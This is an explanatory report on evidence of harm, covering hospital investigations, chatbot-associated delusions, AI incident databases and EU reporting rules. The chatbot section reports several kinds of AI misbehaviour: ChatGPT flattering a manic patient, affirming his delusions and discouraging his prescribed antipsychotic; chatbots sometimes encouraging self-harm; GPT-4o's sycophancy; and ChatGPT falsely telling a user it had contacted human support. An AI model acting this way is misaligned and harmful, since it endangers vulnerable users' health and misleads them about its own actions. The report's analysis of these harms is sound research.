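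An investigation team decides which questions to ask and whom to interview, and looks for root causes, usually with a timeline or a cause-and-effect diagram. Most teams drew up a first version from the medical file and staff interviews before speaking to the family. Relatives might be asked to confirm points already on the timeline, but investigators struggled to take in anything they regarded as a side issue. Teams had eight weeks to finish, with a possible six-week extension. Some relatives were still too distressed to talk by then, and their accounts never entered the report.

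Investigators often treated emotion as a defect in evidence. One hospital manager described a patient who was full of rage and grief and whose story was disjointed. Asked whether the patient's testimony had been useful, the manager said yes, because the patient "had a chance to share his story". In other words, it was useful to the patient, but the investigators did not expect to learn much from it.

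Staff usually got to check the final report, but families usually did not. In one case, a team concluded that an anaesthetist had "acted professionally" during a resuscitation. The patient's mother, whom staff considered a difficult parent, objected. The investigation's outside chair listened to her and realised that the anaesthetist had been medically competent but had communicated badly with her. Her objection corrected the report on a point the medical file was unlikely to include.

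Some of this resembles testimonial injustice, as when investigators discount a mother's account because she has a reputation for being difficult. However, the deadline and the order of the interviews can keep out a family's account even if everyone on the team respects the family. They also affect junior staff. A manager told the researchers that nurses would privately admit that some doctors were hard to phone at night, but none would repeat it in an investigation whose report went to the inspectorate.

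Kok and colleagues interviewed no patients or relatives, so they could show how investigators thought about testimony but not how it felt to give it. They had collected the interviews for other purposes and only later saw a connection with epistemic injustice. They cannot say how often a team reaches a wrong conclusion because it discounted a family's account, and they do not claim that the families were right.

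### Accounts that are wrong

An investigator who believed people who were suffering without checking their accounts would also do harm. In 1984 a man raped Jennifer Thompson, a student in North Carolina. She studied his face to identify him later, then picked out Ronald Cotton, first from photographs and then in a line-up. She was sincere and certain, and juries convicted him twice. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA testing showed that another man was the rapist. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about two-thirds of the first 375 convictions that DNA testing overturned in the United States.

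Police learned from such cases how to test a witness's memory without insulting her. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can run the line-up, warn the witness that the culprit may not be in it, and write down how sure she is before anyone reacts to her choice. A similar approach would suit hospital investigations, where a team could record the family's account before drawing up the timeline, and then compare both with the monitor readings and the phone log. If the account and the timeline still conflicted, the report could include both versions, as Kok and colleagues recommend.

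Benefits offices need such checks too, because the Bulgarian gang's applications were false and some Australians really had been overpaid. But Centrelink could have tested a recipient's account without asking her to find old payslips. It had the legal power to ask her employer, whose payroll records would normally show which fortnights she had worked.

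## Chatbots and mental-health crises: from case reports to rates

Someone who believes that a chatbot reinforced a delusion can often show exactly what it wrote, because the app keeps the conversation, whereas Robodebt's recipients had to hunt for old payslips. Such transcripts helped psychiatrists, journalists and lawyers turn a guess into a recognised harm in about three years. They know much less about how many people it affects, or how often the chatbot is the cause.

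### From a guess to a hospital study

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an early warning in an August 2023 editorial. After trying ChatGPT, he had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions (fixed false beliefs), according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He knew of no verified cases, so he imagined some, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. He also told psychiatrists what to look for. Users then began writing to him about real cases, and relatives wrote even more often.

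Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* drew on 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received in about a year. Many were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. In March 2025 a woman in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had been unable to find a phone number for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Gizmodo could not check the accounts because the FTC had removed identifying details. An FTC spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using such complaints to investigate any AI service, according to FedScoop, which covers government technology.

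Journalists could check more. In 2025 *Rolling Stone* and *The Wall Street Journal* each reported on a man with a history of mental illness whose delusions involving ChatGPT ended in death. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025) that most of his patients with AI-related breakdowns had shown him their chats, and that relatives had told him about the rest.

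The deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, brought a faster response. Both families sued. In August 2025 OpenAI described new safeguards, including referrals to crisis lines, and Character.AI, the service Setzer had used, later announced an end to open-ended role-play for under-18s (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). That September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children and teenagers (Ortutay, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, 2025). The orders were for a study with no specific law-enforcement purpose. They also focused on minors, although every complainant whose age Gizmodo published was at least 30.

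Two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards. By February 2026 a court had coordinated several of the cases into one Californian proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances, which is fair, though OpenAI holds some of the missing facts. Unlike journalists or psychiatrists, plaintiffs can use a lawsuit to force a company to hand over internal documents.

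Clinical evidence came later than the press stories. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, Østergaard (2025) called for proper case reports, interviews with patients and experiments on volunteers. In October 2025, *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, an article by Augustin for German psychiatrists, still relied on American news reports and expected German cases to follow. By the end of the year, Joseph Pierre and colleagues in California had published the case of a medical professional who believed she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT. Research was still limited in August 2026, when *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covered 119 articles. Only seven concerned psychosis, and six of those were conceptual.

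### One man and his transcript

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a British man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He went to an emergency department with his partner and a friend, both worried about him. A week earlier he had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, a liquid preparation of the same drug, a gram of ketamine, some cocaine and four beers. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He was euphoric, spoke very fast, and believed that his brain had been perfected and that somebody should study it. He had also been having long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model.

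He later gave his doctors a transcript of the chats, which had continued while he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan or release a two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, the answer included "You're not broken. You're expanding". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and suggested how to brand and promote his revelations.

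The transcript shows that ChatGPT affirmed the man's delusions and contradicted his doctors, so nobody has to rely on his memory of a time when he was psychotic.

The transcript cannot show why he became ill. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and describe any contribution from the chatbot as speculative. He also had gambling debts, stress at work and a bereavement. His lack of sleep is especially hard to interpret, since it can trigger mania, result from it, or come from sitting up all night with a chatbot. His recovery doesn't identify the cause either, because the hospital stopped his access to ChatGPT while it was also giving him medication, restoring his sleep and keeping him away from drugs.

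The evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment seems better, because he cited its advice when he first refused olanzapine. But he refused the drug again weeks later, after agreeing to limit his chatbot use, so he might have refused it anyway. He also reports putting the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested seeing a doctor or another health professional. This is useful evidence that chatbots can respond differently, although a single prompt is a much easier test than a long conversation.

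Other case reports are complicated by the patient's other symptoms or earlier illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions, a low fever and total insomnia. Her parents took her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached hospital, so the fever cannot explain them. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for psychosis when he started spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot therefore did not start his illness, but it may have made treatment harder.

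A Danish student who became manic in 2025 had no history of mental illness, took no drugs and generally slept about eight hours a night. He had been using ChatGPT intensively for weeks, and it kept confirming his belief that he could protect Europe from American tariffs. These facts rule out the most obvious alternative explanations, but both his parents had recently become seriously ill, and some people have a first manic episode in their twenties without ever using a chatbot.

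Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom they found through a support group. They had a language model label the 391,562 messages and checked a sample of the labels by hand. They also read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal, and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in about 56 per cent of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. Because the study included only people who reported harm, and left out logs with no sign of delusions, it cannot show how often heavy chatbot use leads to delusions.

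### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI could look at far more conversations. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million.

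| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total. The numbers also cover only one week, and if different people are in crisis each week, many more are affected over a year.

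OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, and an automated system flagged those that seemed to match. Nobody examined the users. The company acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to find rare crises will also flag people who are well. Suppose that 80,000 of the 800 million users are psychotic or manic, and the system catches 72,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags six in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 480,000 people. The published share would then be 0.07 per cent, but only about one flagged user in eight would be ill. The system could also miss people who never mention their delusions. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so outsiders cannot tell which mistake is more common.

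Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show that ChatGPT caused the crises. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. At that rate, more than 2.5 million ChatGPT users would have it. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year. Many of these people would type something alarming into any program that answered them. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without it.

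In its February 2026 update, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. At the old rates, 900 million users would include 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI had already warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first ones, which will make it hard to tell whether the problem is growing.

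OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's replies are more informative about what the company can fix, because a reply that confirms a delusion is a fault even if the user was already ill. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92 per cent of the time, according to an automated grader, up from 27 per cent for the previous version. However, the company set the standard itself, and the clinicians it asked to judge replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

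### What doctors wrote down

Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the hospital's records after noticing more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022. The notes of 28 patients, about one in 7,700, described chatbot use that made psychosis worse.

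The researchers classed only three of the 28 patients as previously healthy people whose symptoms the chatbot had set off. In 18 cases they judged that it had amplified symptoms the patient already had. Although 17 patients were in their first psychotic episode, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. Doctors recorded 24 of the cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became notorious for sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. The model may have contributed to these cases, but ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users in that period, and doctors learned to ask about it.

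The similarity between OpenAI's figures and the rate of 0.013 per cent in Bergson and colleagues' hospital study means very little, although the researchers write that the two converge. OpenAI counted messages and weekly users with possible signs of a crisis, whereas the hospital study counted mental health patients whose doctors had linked their psychosis to a chatbot at some point in more than three years.

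Moore and colleagues report that a Danish search of psychiatric notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reports that the search covered about 54,000 patients. The resulting rate, 0.07 per cent, is five times the Vanderbilt rate, partly because the Danish researchers did not limit their search to psychosis. Both studies probably missed many cases, since a chatbot appears in the notes only if somebody mentions it and a clinician thinks it worth recording.

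### A useful name and a misleading one

The people who complained to the FTC in spring 2025 had no shared term for what had happened to them. One wrote of "trauma by simulation" and another of "epistemic gaslighting". By that summer newspapers were using "AI psychosis", a term users could search for and doctors could ask about. Moore and colleagues argue that a shared term can help more people come forward, much as "sexual harassment" did for women in Carmita Wood's position.

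The Danish student's experience supports them. He had mentioned ChatGPT when he was admitted, but the staff did not pursue it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions in the United States, which said the newspaper had been unable to find any Danish cases. He contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the full conversation only after that, and settled on a diagnosis of mania because of it.

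Many psychiatrists nevertheless dislike the name because it implies that AI causes the psychosis. Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the Californian case report, prefers "AI-associated psychosis". In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares heavy chatbot use to a patient's frequent showers when manic, which are an early sign of the mania rather than its cause. He thinks a chatbot might also worsen an episode or make it start sooner, but considers it unlikely to trigger one in someone with no underlying vulnerability.

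"AI psychosis" is also not an established diagnosis, although it sounds like a new disease. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, stresses this, and Hudon and Stip (2025) use the term only as a descriptive label in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom. Psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking, which are absent from many of the reported cases.

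A popular label can hide harms that don't fit it. ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely assured one FTC complainant, who had dangerously high blood pressure but was not delusional, that it had contacted human support and had saved hours of their writing. Sarma describes a colleague's patient who asks ChatGPT about the same ache twenty times a day. Each answer is reasonable, but the repetition may be feeding her anxiety. A search of medical notes for psychosis would miss both people.

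### Who does not appear in the evidence

Relatives supplied much of what doctors and journalists know. A mother complained to the FTC, parents found the 13-year-old's messages, and a partner described the British man's conversations. If he had lived alone, he might have reached hospital much later, or the police might have found him first. After a suicide, relatives are usually the ones who open the phone and hire a lawyer. The case reports and lawsuits therefore probably miss people who are homeless, estranged from their families or living far from them, although OpenAI's automated count could include them.

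The evidence also leaves out some people because of their language. Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs because they were not in English, and kept only 19. OpenAI consulted clinicians who had practised in 60 countries, but it published no separate rates by language or country. If its system detects suicidal intent less reliably in Bengali than in English, the overall figure would barely show it. The Vanderbilt study recorded race, and 21 of its 28 patients were white. Without knowing the racial mix of all the hospital's mental health patients, nobody can tell whether doctors were missing cases among Black patients.

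People diagnosed with psychosis are also less likely to be believed. One complainant told the FTC that OpenAI had stolen their "soulprint" and used it to update ChatGPT. The theft is almost certainly a delusion, but the complaint also describes what ChatGPT wrote, which an investigator can check in the log. An official who dismissed the whole complaint because the writer seemed ill would miss the account most relevant to the harm.

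Accepting every complaint at face value would also be a mistake. Several complainants treated ChatGPT's statements about itself as proof, including one who reported that it had told them it was programmed to deceive users. A chat log can confirm that ChatGPT produced such a statement, but the statement is poor evidence of how the company designed the system, because chatbots readily generate such claims, especially when a user presses for them.

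### The case for doubt

Sceptics suspect a moral panic, in which a few shocking stories make a rare or old problem look like a new epidemic. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their time into their delusions. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients have feared radios, satellites and implanted chips, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. The Vanderbilt researchers found another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but with no chatbot use recorded in their notes, so AI may simply have been the theme of their delusions, as radio was for earlier patients.

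Publicity can also increase the number of reports without more people becoming ill. Once relatives have read about AI psychosis, they look through the person's phone and blame a conversation they would once have ignored. Parents similarly blamed the MMR vaccine when their children's autism became noticeable soon after it. Chatbots may also prevent some crises. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. But that chatbot was built for treatment, so the trial is weak evidence of how a general-purpose chatbot affects somebody who is becoming manic.

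The comparison with older technology also has a weakness, because a radio does not answer a frightened listener, remember his theory and add to it. The transcripts show chatbots doing this, which gives doctors a plausible mechanism to examine line by line. Sceptics have a stronger case against estimates of how many people chatbots have made ill, because no study yet supports one.

A steady overall rate of psychosis would not show that chatbots are safe. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, according to a large international review, which would mean 216,000 new cases among 800 million people even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots caused another 5,000, the total would rise by only about 2 per cent, and most countries' health statistics are too rough to detect that.

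## How AI incident databases decide what is recorded

When health statistics are too rough to detect a harm, researchers can still collect individual cases. Three public projects do this for AI systems of every kind. Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news articles. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's records.

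In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to one. If a scammer cloned a man's voice to get money from his grandmother and a bank clerk stopped the transfer, the AI Incident Database's editors would record an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would probably be a hazard.

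### From a news story to a record

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on Rebecca Green, who had let her urologist use an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. She agreed partly because she didn't want to annoy the doctor. The scribe falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. By late September the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed her case as incident 1695.

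A story like Green's enters the AI Incident Database only if somebody submits it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or use Google Translate to cover other languages. The earliest records depended even more on what was easy to find. According to the database's history, its compilers ran Google searches and opened promising links from the first three pages of results.

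An editor then applies five tests, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence from at least one source. To judge the causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Green's case passes easily. A chatbot outage that affects thousands of people normally fails, because inconvenience alone doesn't count as harm. A model's bad benchmark score also fails if nobody outside the evaluation was affected.

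The editors record public allegations without trying to establish who is right, and mark them with words such as "reportedly". This makes them more open to testimony than a court or a benefits office. They prefer court filings, regulators' notices and independent journalism, but they can base a record on a firsthand social media post, provided it is the only direct evidence and somebody can preserve or corroborate it.

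Next, the editor decides whether the event is new. If Green sued, or a regulator investigated the scribe, the editor would add the related documents to incident 1695 instead of opening another record. If the same scribe falsely recorded a drug habit for another patient in much the same way, the editor would normally classify that as a "variant", a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

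Finally, the editor fills in who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which technology was involved. The guidance favours describing victims as a group, such as "elderly scam victims", and naming them only when that helps. For some records, two annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also independently classify the harm in more detail, and others review the result, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*.

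The bookkeeper rejected by the screening tool would have more trouble than Green. Her complaint is in the employer's files, so no public source exists. She could write about it online, and an editor might accept the post, since Atherton and McGregor provide a template for allegations that a system screened people out. But without her score, she would struggle to show that the tool changed the outcome. She would also need to know that the database exists, or a contributor would have to happen to see her post.

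### News feeds and language models

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers to find and classify incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each group gets the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.

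This process produces far more entries than the volunteers do. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in spring 2026, when the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. By September, the newest incident in that database was number 1697, though the total is slightly lower if editors have retired duplicate records.

Much of the difference comes from counting the same event more than once. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025 and found 85 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, four individual cases remained. The monitor can therefore record several incidents for one victim whose story stays in the news for months, and it does not record victims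 whose stories no newspaper prints.

The MIT tracker starts from the AI Incident Database, so it omits anyone the database's volunteers and editors have missed. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes how a language model rates each incident for 13 types of harm, including financial loss, physical harm and psychological harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT group reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is useful evidence about the ratings, but not about which incidents reached the database.

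### How the chances multiply

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages at which a harm can drop out. Somebody has to detect it, attribute it to AI, make a record that survives, and pass that record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. They warn that biases at these stages multiply. Three combined stages are enough to show why this matters:

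recorded incidents = true harms × chance that somebody recognises AI's role × chance that somebody then reports it × chance that editors then accept it

Two invented groups of equal size illustrate the effect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True harms | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of recognition | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a report, once recognised | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of acceptance, once reported | 0.5 | 0.25 |
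| Recorded incidents | 10 | 2 |

Group B suffers four times as much harm as Group A but has a fifth as many records, so it looks safer. Group A might be English-speaking chatbot users who can show a journalist their transcripts. Group B might be like the people in an example from Mengesha and colleagues, in which a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. None of those residents can afford to fight it, and no journalist reports it.

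Equalizing the chances at any one stage would still leave Group B with fewer records than Group A's ten. Group B would have four if editors accepted reports from both groups equally often, five with equal recognition, and eight with equal reporting. It would have 40, matching its share of the harm, only if the chances were equal at every stage. Researchers can't simply adjust the totals to correct for this, because outside an invented example they rarely know any of these chances.

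Trends can be more reliable than totals. If the chance that a harm is recorded stays the same and the harm to Group B doubles, its records should also double. But that chance can change quickly. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI incident reports rose 50 per cent year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. More harm, wider use of AI or more newspaper interest could explain the rise. Databases also add some events late. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case that a local station had reported in October 2022, in which a Kansas police officer had used a licence-plate reader to stalk his wife.

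Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from about 60 to 33 per cent. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. The estimates suggest that chatbots were becoming less dangerous per conversation, but someone who read only the database might conclude the opposite.

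The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures, whose error rates are unknown, to other companies' chatbots. Even so, a moderate error could not explain the gap between two entries and 2.4 million bad responses. Most of those responses probably led to no injury that a journalist could report.

### Who appears in the records

*Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) is the most detailed study of victims in the AI Incident Database. The researchers used a language model with a structured set of questions to read 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents. The model identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities, such as age, class, race and gender, with 98 per cent accuracy.

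Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender, although risk assessments that consider overlapping identities usually cover only race and gender. Bogucka and colleagues also report that harm was "amplified up to three times" for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour, and upper-class political elites. They conclude that companies should assess combinations of identities instead of checking one at a time.

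A group's share of recorded harm can differ from its share of actual harm, as with political elites. A faked video of a senator has an obvious link to AI and a famous victim, so reporters will cover it and database editors can easily accept it. If harms to politicians are three times as likely as other harms to be recorded, they will be overrepresented threefold relative to other harms, even if politicians suffer no more than anyone else. Harms to lower-class people of colour may be less likely to be recorded, in which case their true excess of harm would be larger than the recorded excess. But journalists have also learned to look for racial bias in AI, so it is uncertain whether these harms are under- or overrepresented.

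The 98 per cent accuracy figure covers only how well the model read the reports, which may leave out details about the victims. A newspaper, for example, may mention a victim's race only when race is part of the story. The study counted 1,513 subjects in 1,200 incidents, or about 1.3 per incident, so it can't have counted each person separately when an incident hurt thousands. Companies have good reason to add age and politics to their checks, since the study found many documented cases, but its counts don't show which group AI harms most.

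*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which analyses harmed groups in the same database, similarly warns that its results don't represent all AI harm. Some commercial readers are less careful. PPC Land's headline *Most AI harm comes from software, not robots, 1,400 incidents show* (2026) is a claim about harm in the world, but the analysis it reports, by the Swedish documentation company Paligo, counted 1,406 recorded incidents.

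Databases can also record many incidents involving a group without including any accounts from its members. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third public repository, AIAAIC. Every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child. An adult may describe the event accurately and still leave out what the child found most upsetting, or why the child told nobody.

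### Countries and languages

All three repositories in that study rely mainly on English-language sources. Its researchers did not record where the incidents happened, so they could not say which countries were missing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and organisations.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the seven most common locations in AIAAIC. One of them is "Global", with 2.3 per cent of incidents, so no country outside the list can have more than that. This distribution might partly reflect where companies first introduced AI systems. To measure the gap between recorded and actual harms, researchers would need to compare the records with an independent count of harms in several languages, for instance from surveys.

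The projects have tried to widen their coverage. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to search local outlets and use non-English terms when feasible, and in September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a knife attack in Zurich reported by a German-language Swiss newspaper. The OECD's system ranks news outlets within their own countries when it selects articles to summarise, which stops American newspapers from dominating the summaries, but it does this only after an event has entered the feed. The projects still miss harms that no outlet has reported.

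### Harms that never become an event

Some harms are missing because they are spread too thinly. Suppose a delivery app's pay algorithm wrongly takes two pounds a week from each of 200,000 couriers. Together they lose 20.8 million pounds a year, but each courier sees only their own pay and may not notice. Even if one did, a newspaper would be unlikely to report a two-pound loss, and a database editor might class it as a routine problem. If the chance of getting through any one stage is zero, the formula gives zero records, however many people lose money.

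The MIT group acknowledges that its scale "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", and gives job losses as an example. The language model rates one incident at a time, and the couriers have no incident for it to rate, so a more sensitive model would not fix the problem. Slow harms are hard to record for a similar reason. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event.

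A statistician with the app's payroll data could find the missing money. But the editorial guide classifies a study that shows a pattern without identifying particular events as an "issue", the database's category for hazards and concerns that it doesn't count as incidents. This nearly reverses medicine's ranking of evidence, because a single patient with a false note in her file gets an incident number, while a comparison of 200,000 pay records may not. The rule is sensible because editors need to know where one incident ends and the next begins, but it can exclude from the incident count the kind of evidence that revealed bias in hospital algorithms and mortgage lending.

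Editors have made exceptions. The AI Incident Database lists the higher false-positive rates for Black and Asian people in British police facial recognition as incident 1305. An older record covers researchers' findings of racial, gender and socioeconomic bias in software that reads chest X-rays. The couriers' case might also be recorded if they brought a class action, because a lawsuit could identify the app, the period and the payments. But somebody would first have to discover the shortfall, and the couriers would need a lawyer willing to pursue it.

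For harms that are very common, diffuse or private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, as well as data from the companies that run the systems. A survey could ask a random sample of couriers for their pay records without waiting for anyone to complain.

### What the databases can show

The AI Incident Database's stated purpose is to help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes. The people who run it do not claim to measure how common AI harm is. Atherton and McGregor warn that it is weakest when readers treat it as a complete census, and they warn against comparing the safety of systems by incident counts without a sound denominator. They acknowledge that it probably underrepresents harms to marginalised groups and harms in ordinary administration.

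One good record can serve that purpose. A clinic choosing an AI scribe can learn from Green's case that such software may invent drug use, and have doctors check the notes, without knowing how often it happens. The records also drew attention to harms that conventional product testing neglected. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early analysis from the AI Incident Database, found that only 24 per cent of incidents concerned physical health and safety, the kind of harm that laboratory tests and certification can address. More than half involved psychology, civil liberties, or social and political systems.

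The databases also let outsiders document incidents that companies have not. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares. It classes an incident as "missed" when the company's filing did not disclose that type of risk. A missed incident doesn't prove that the company concealed anything, since the incident may have cost it nothing. But investors could not have made this comparison without a public record of incidents.

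Mengesha and colleagues also use the records as a lower bound, because true harm can't be less than the harm already documented. This is reasonable for checked cases, but a raw total from the OECD's monitor is a poor lower bound because 85 matches yielded only four cases. Some allegations in either database may also be false.

The defence that databases show what can happen is weaker for people whose harms are unlikely to be recorded. In the invented example, each harm to Group B has a one in 200 chance of being recorded. If 100 people in that group suffered a new kind of harm, and their chances were independent, the probability that none of those harms would be recorded is 61 per cent. For 100 people in Group A, with a one in ten chance each, it is about 0.003 per cent. A developer who consulted the database to learn what might go wrong would almost certainly find Group A's problem but probably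 miss Group B's.

Researchers can reduce this risk by looking beyond the news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses language models to find descriptions of AI harm in Reddit comments, including harms that no journalist has reported. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers expect their results to underrepresent older people, women and people who don't speak English. They suggest applying the method to forums in other languages and to platforms used mainly on phones. That could reach some of the couriers, if they complain to one another online about their pay.

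## Which AI harms the law requires companies to report

Incident databases depend on journalists, volunteers and people who complain in public. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that instead require companies to report certain harms to the government. Companies have logs, test results and complaints that journalists usually can't get, so these laws could reveal harms that the databases miss. But the American laws cover only a few extreme events, and the main European requirement to report discrimination will probably have no effect before December 2027.

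### What counts in Europe

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Many of its rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include safety parts of some regulated products and software for listed purposes such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and recognising faces for the police. Other rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies that provide the most capable of these models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have extra duties.

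Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

Because breaches of rights count, a company may have to report unlawful discrimination even if nobody was injured and nothing was damaged.

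The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the official wording of the main reporting duty, which falls on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it. The provider must tell the authority in the country where the incident happened within 15 days after it or, where applicable, its customer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several EU countries. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected disabled applicants in three countries could therefore have the same two-day deadline as the collapse of a power grid.

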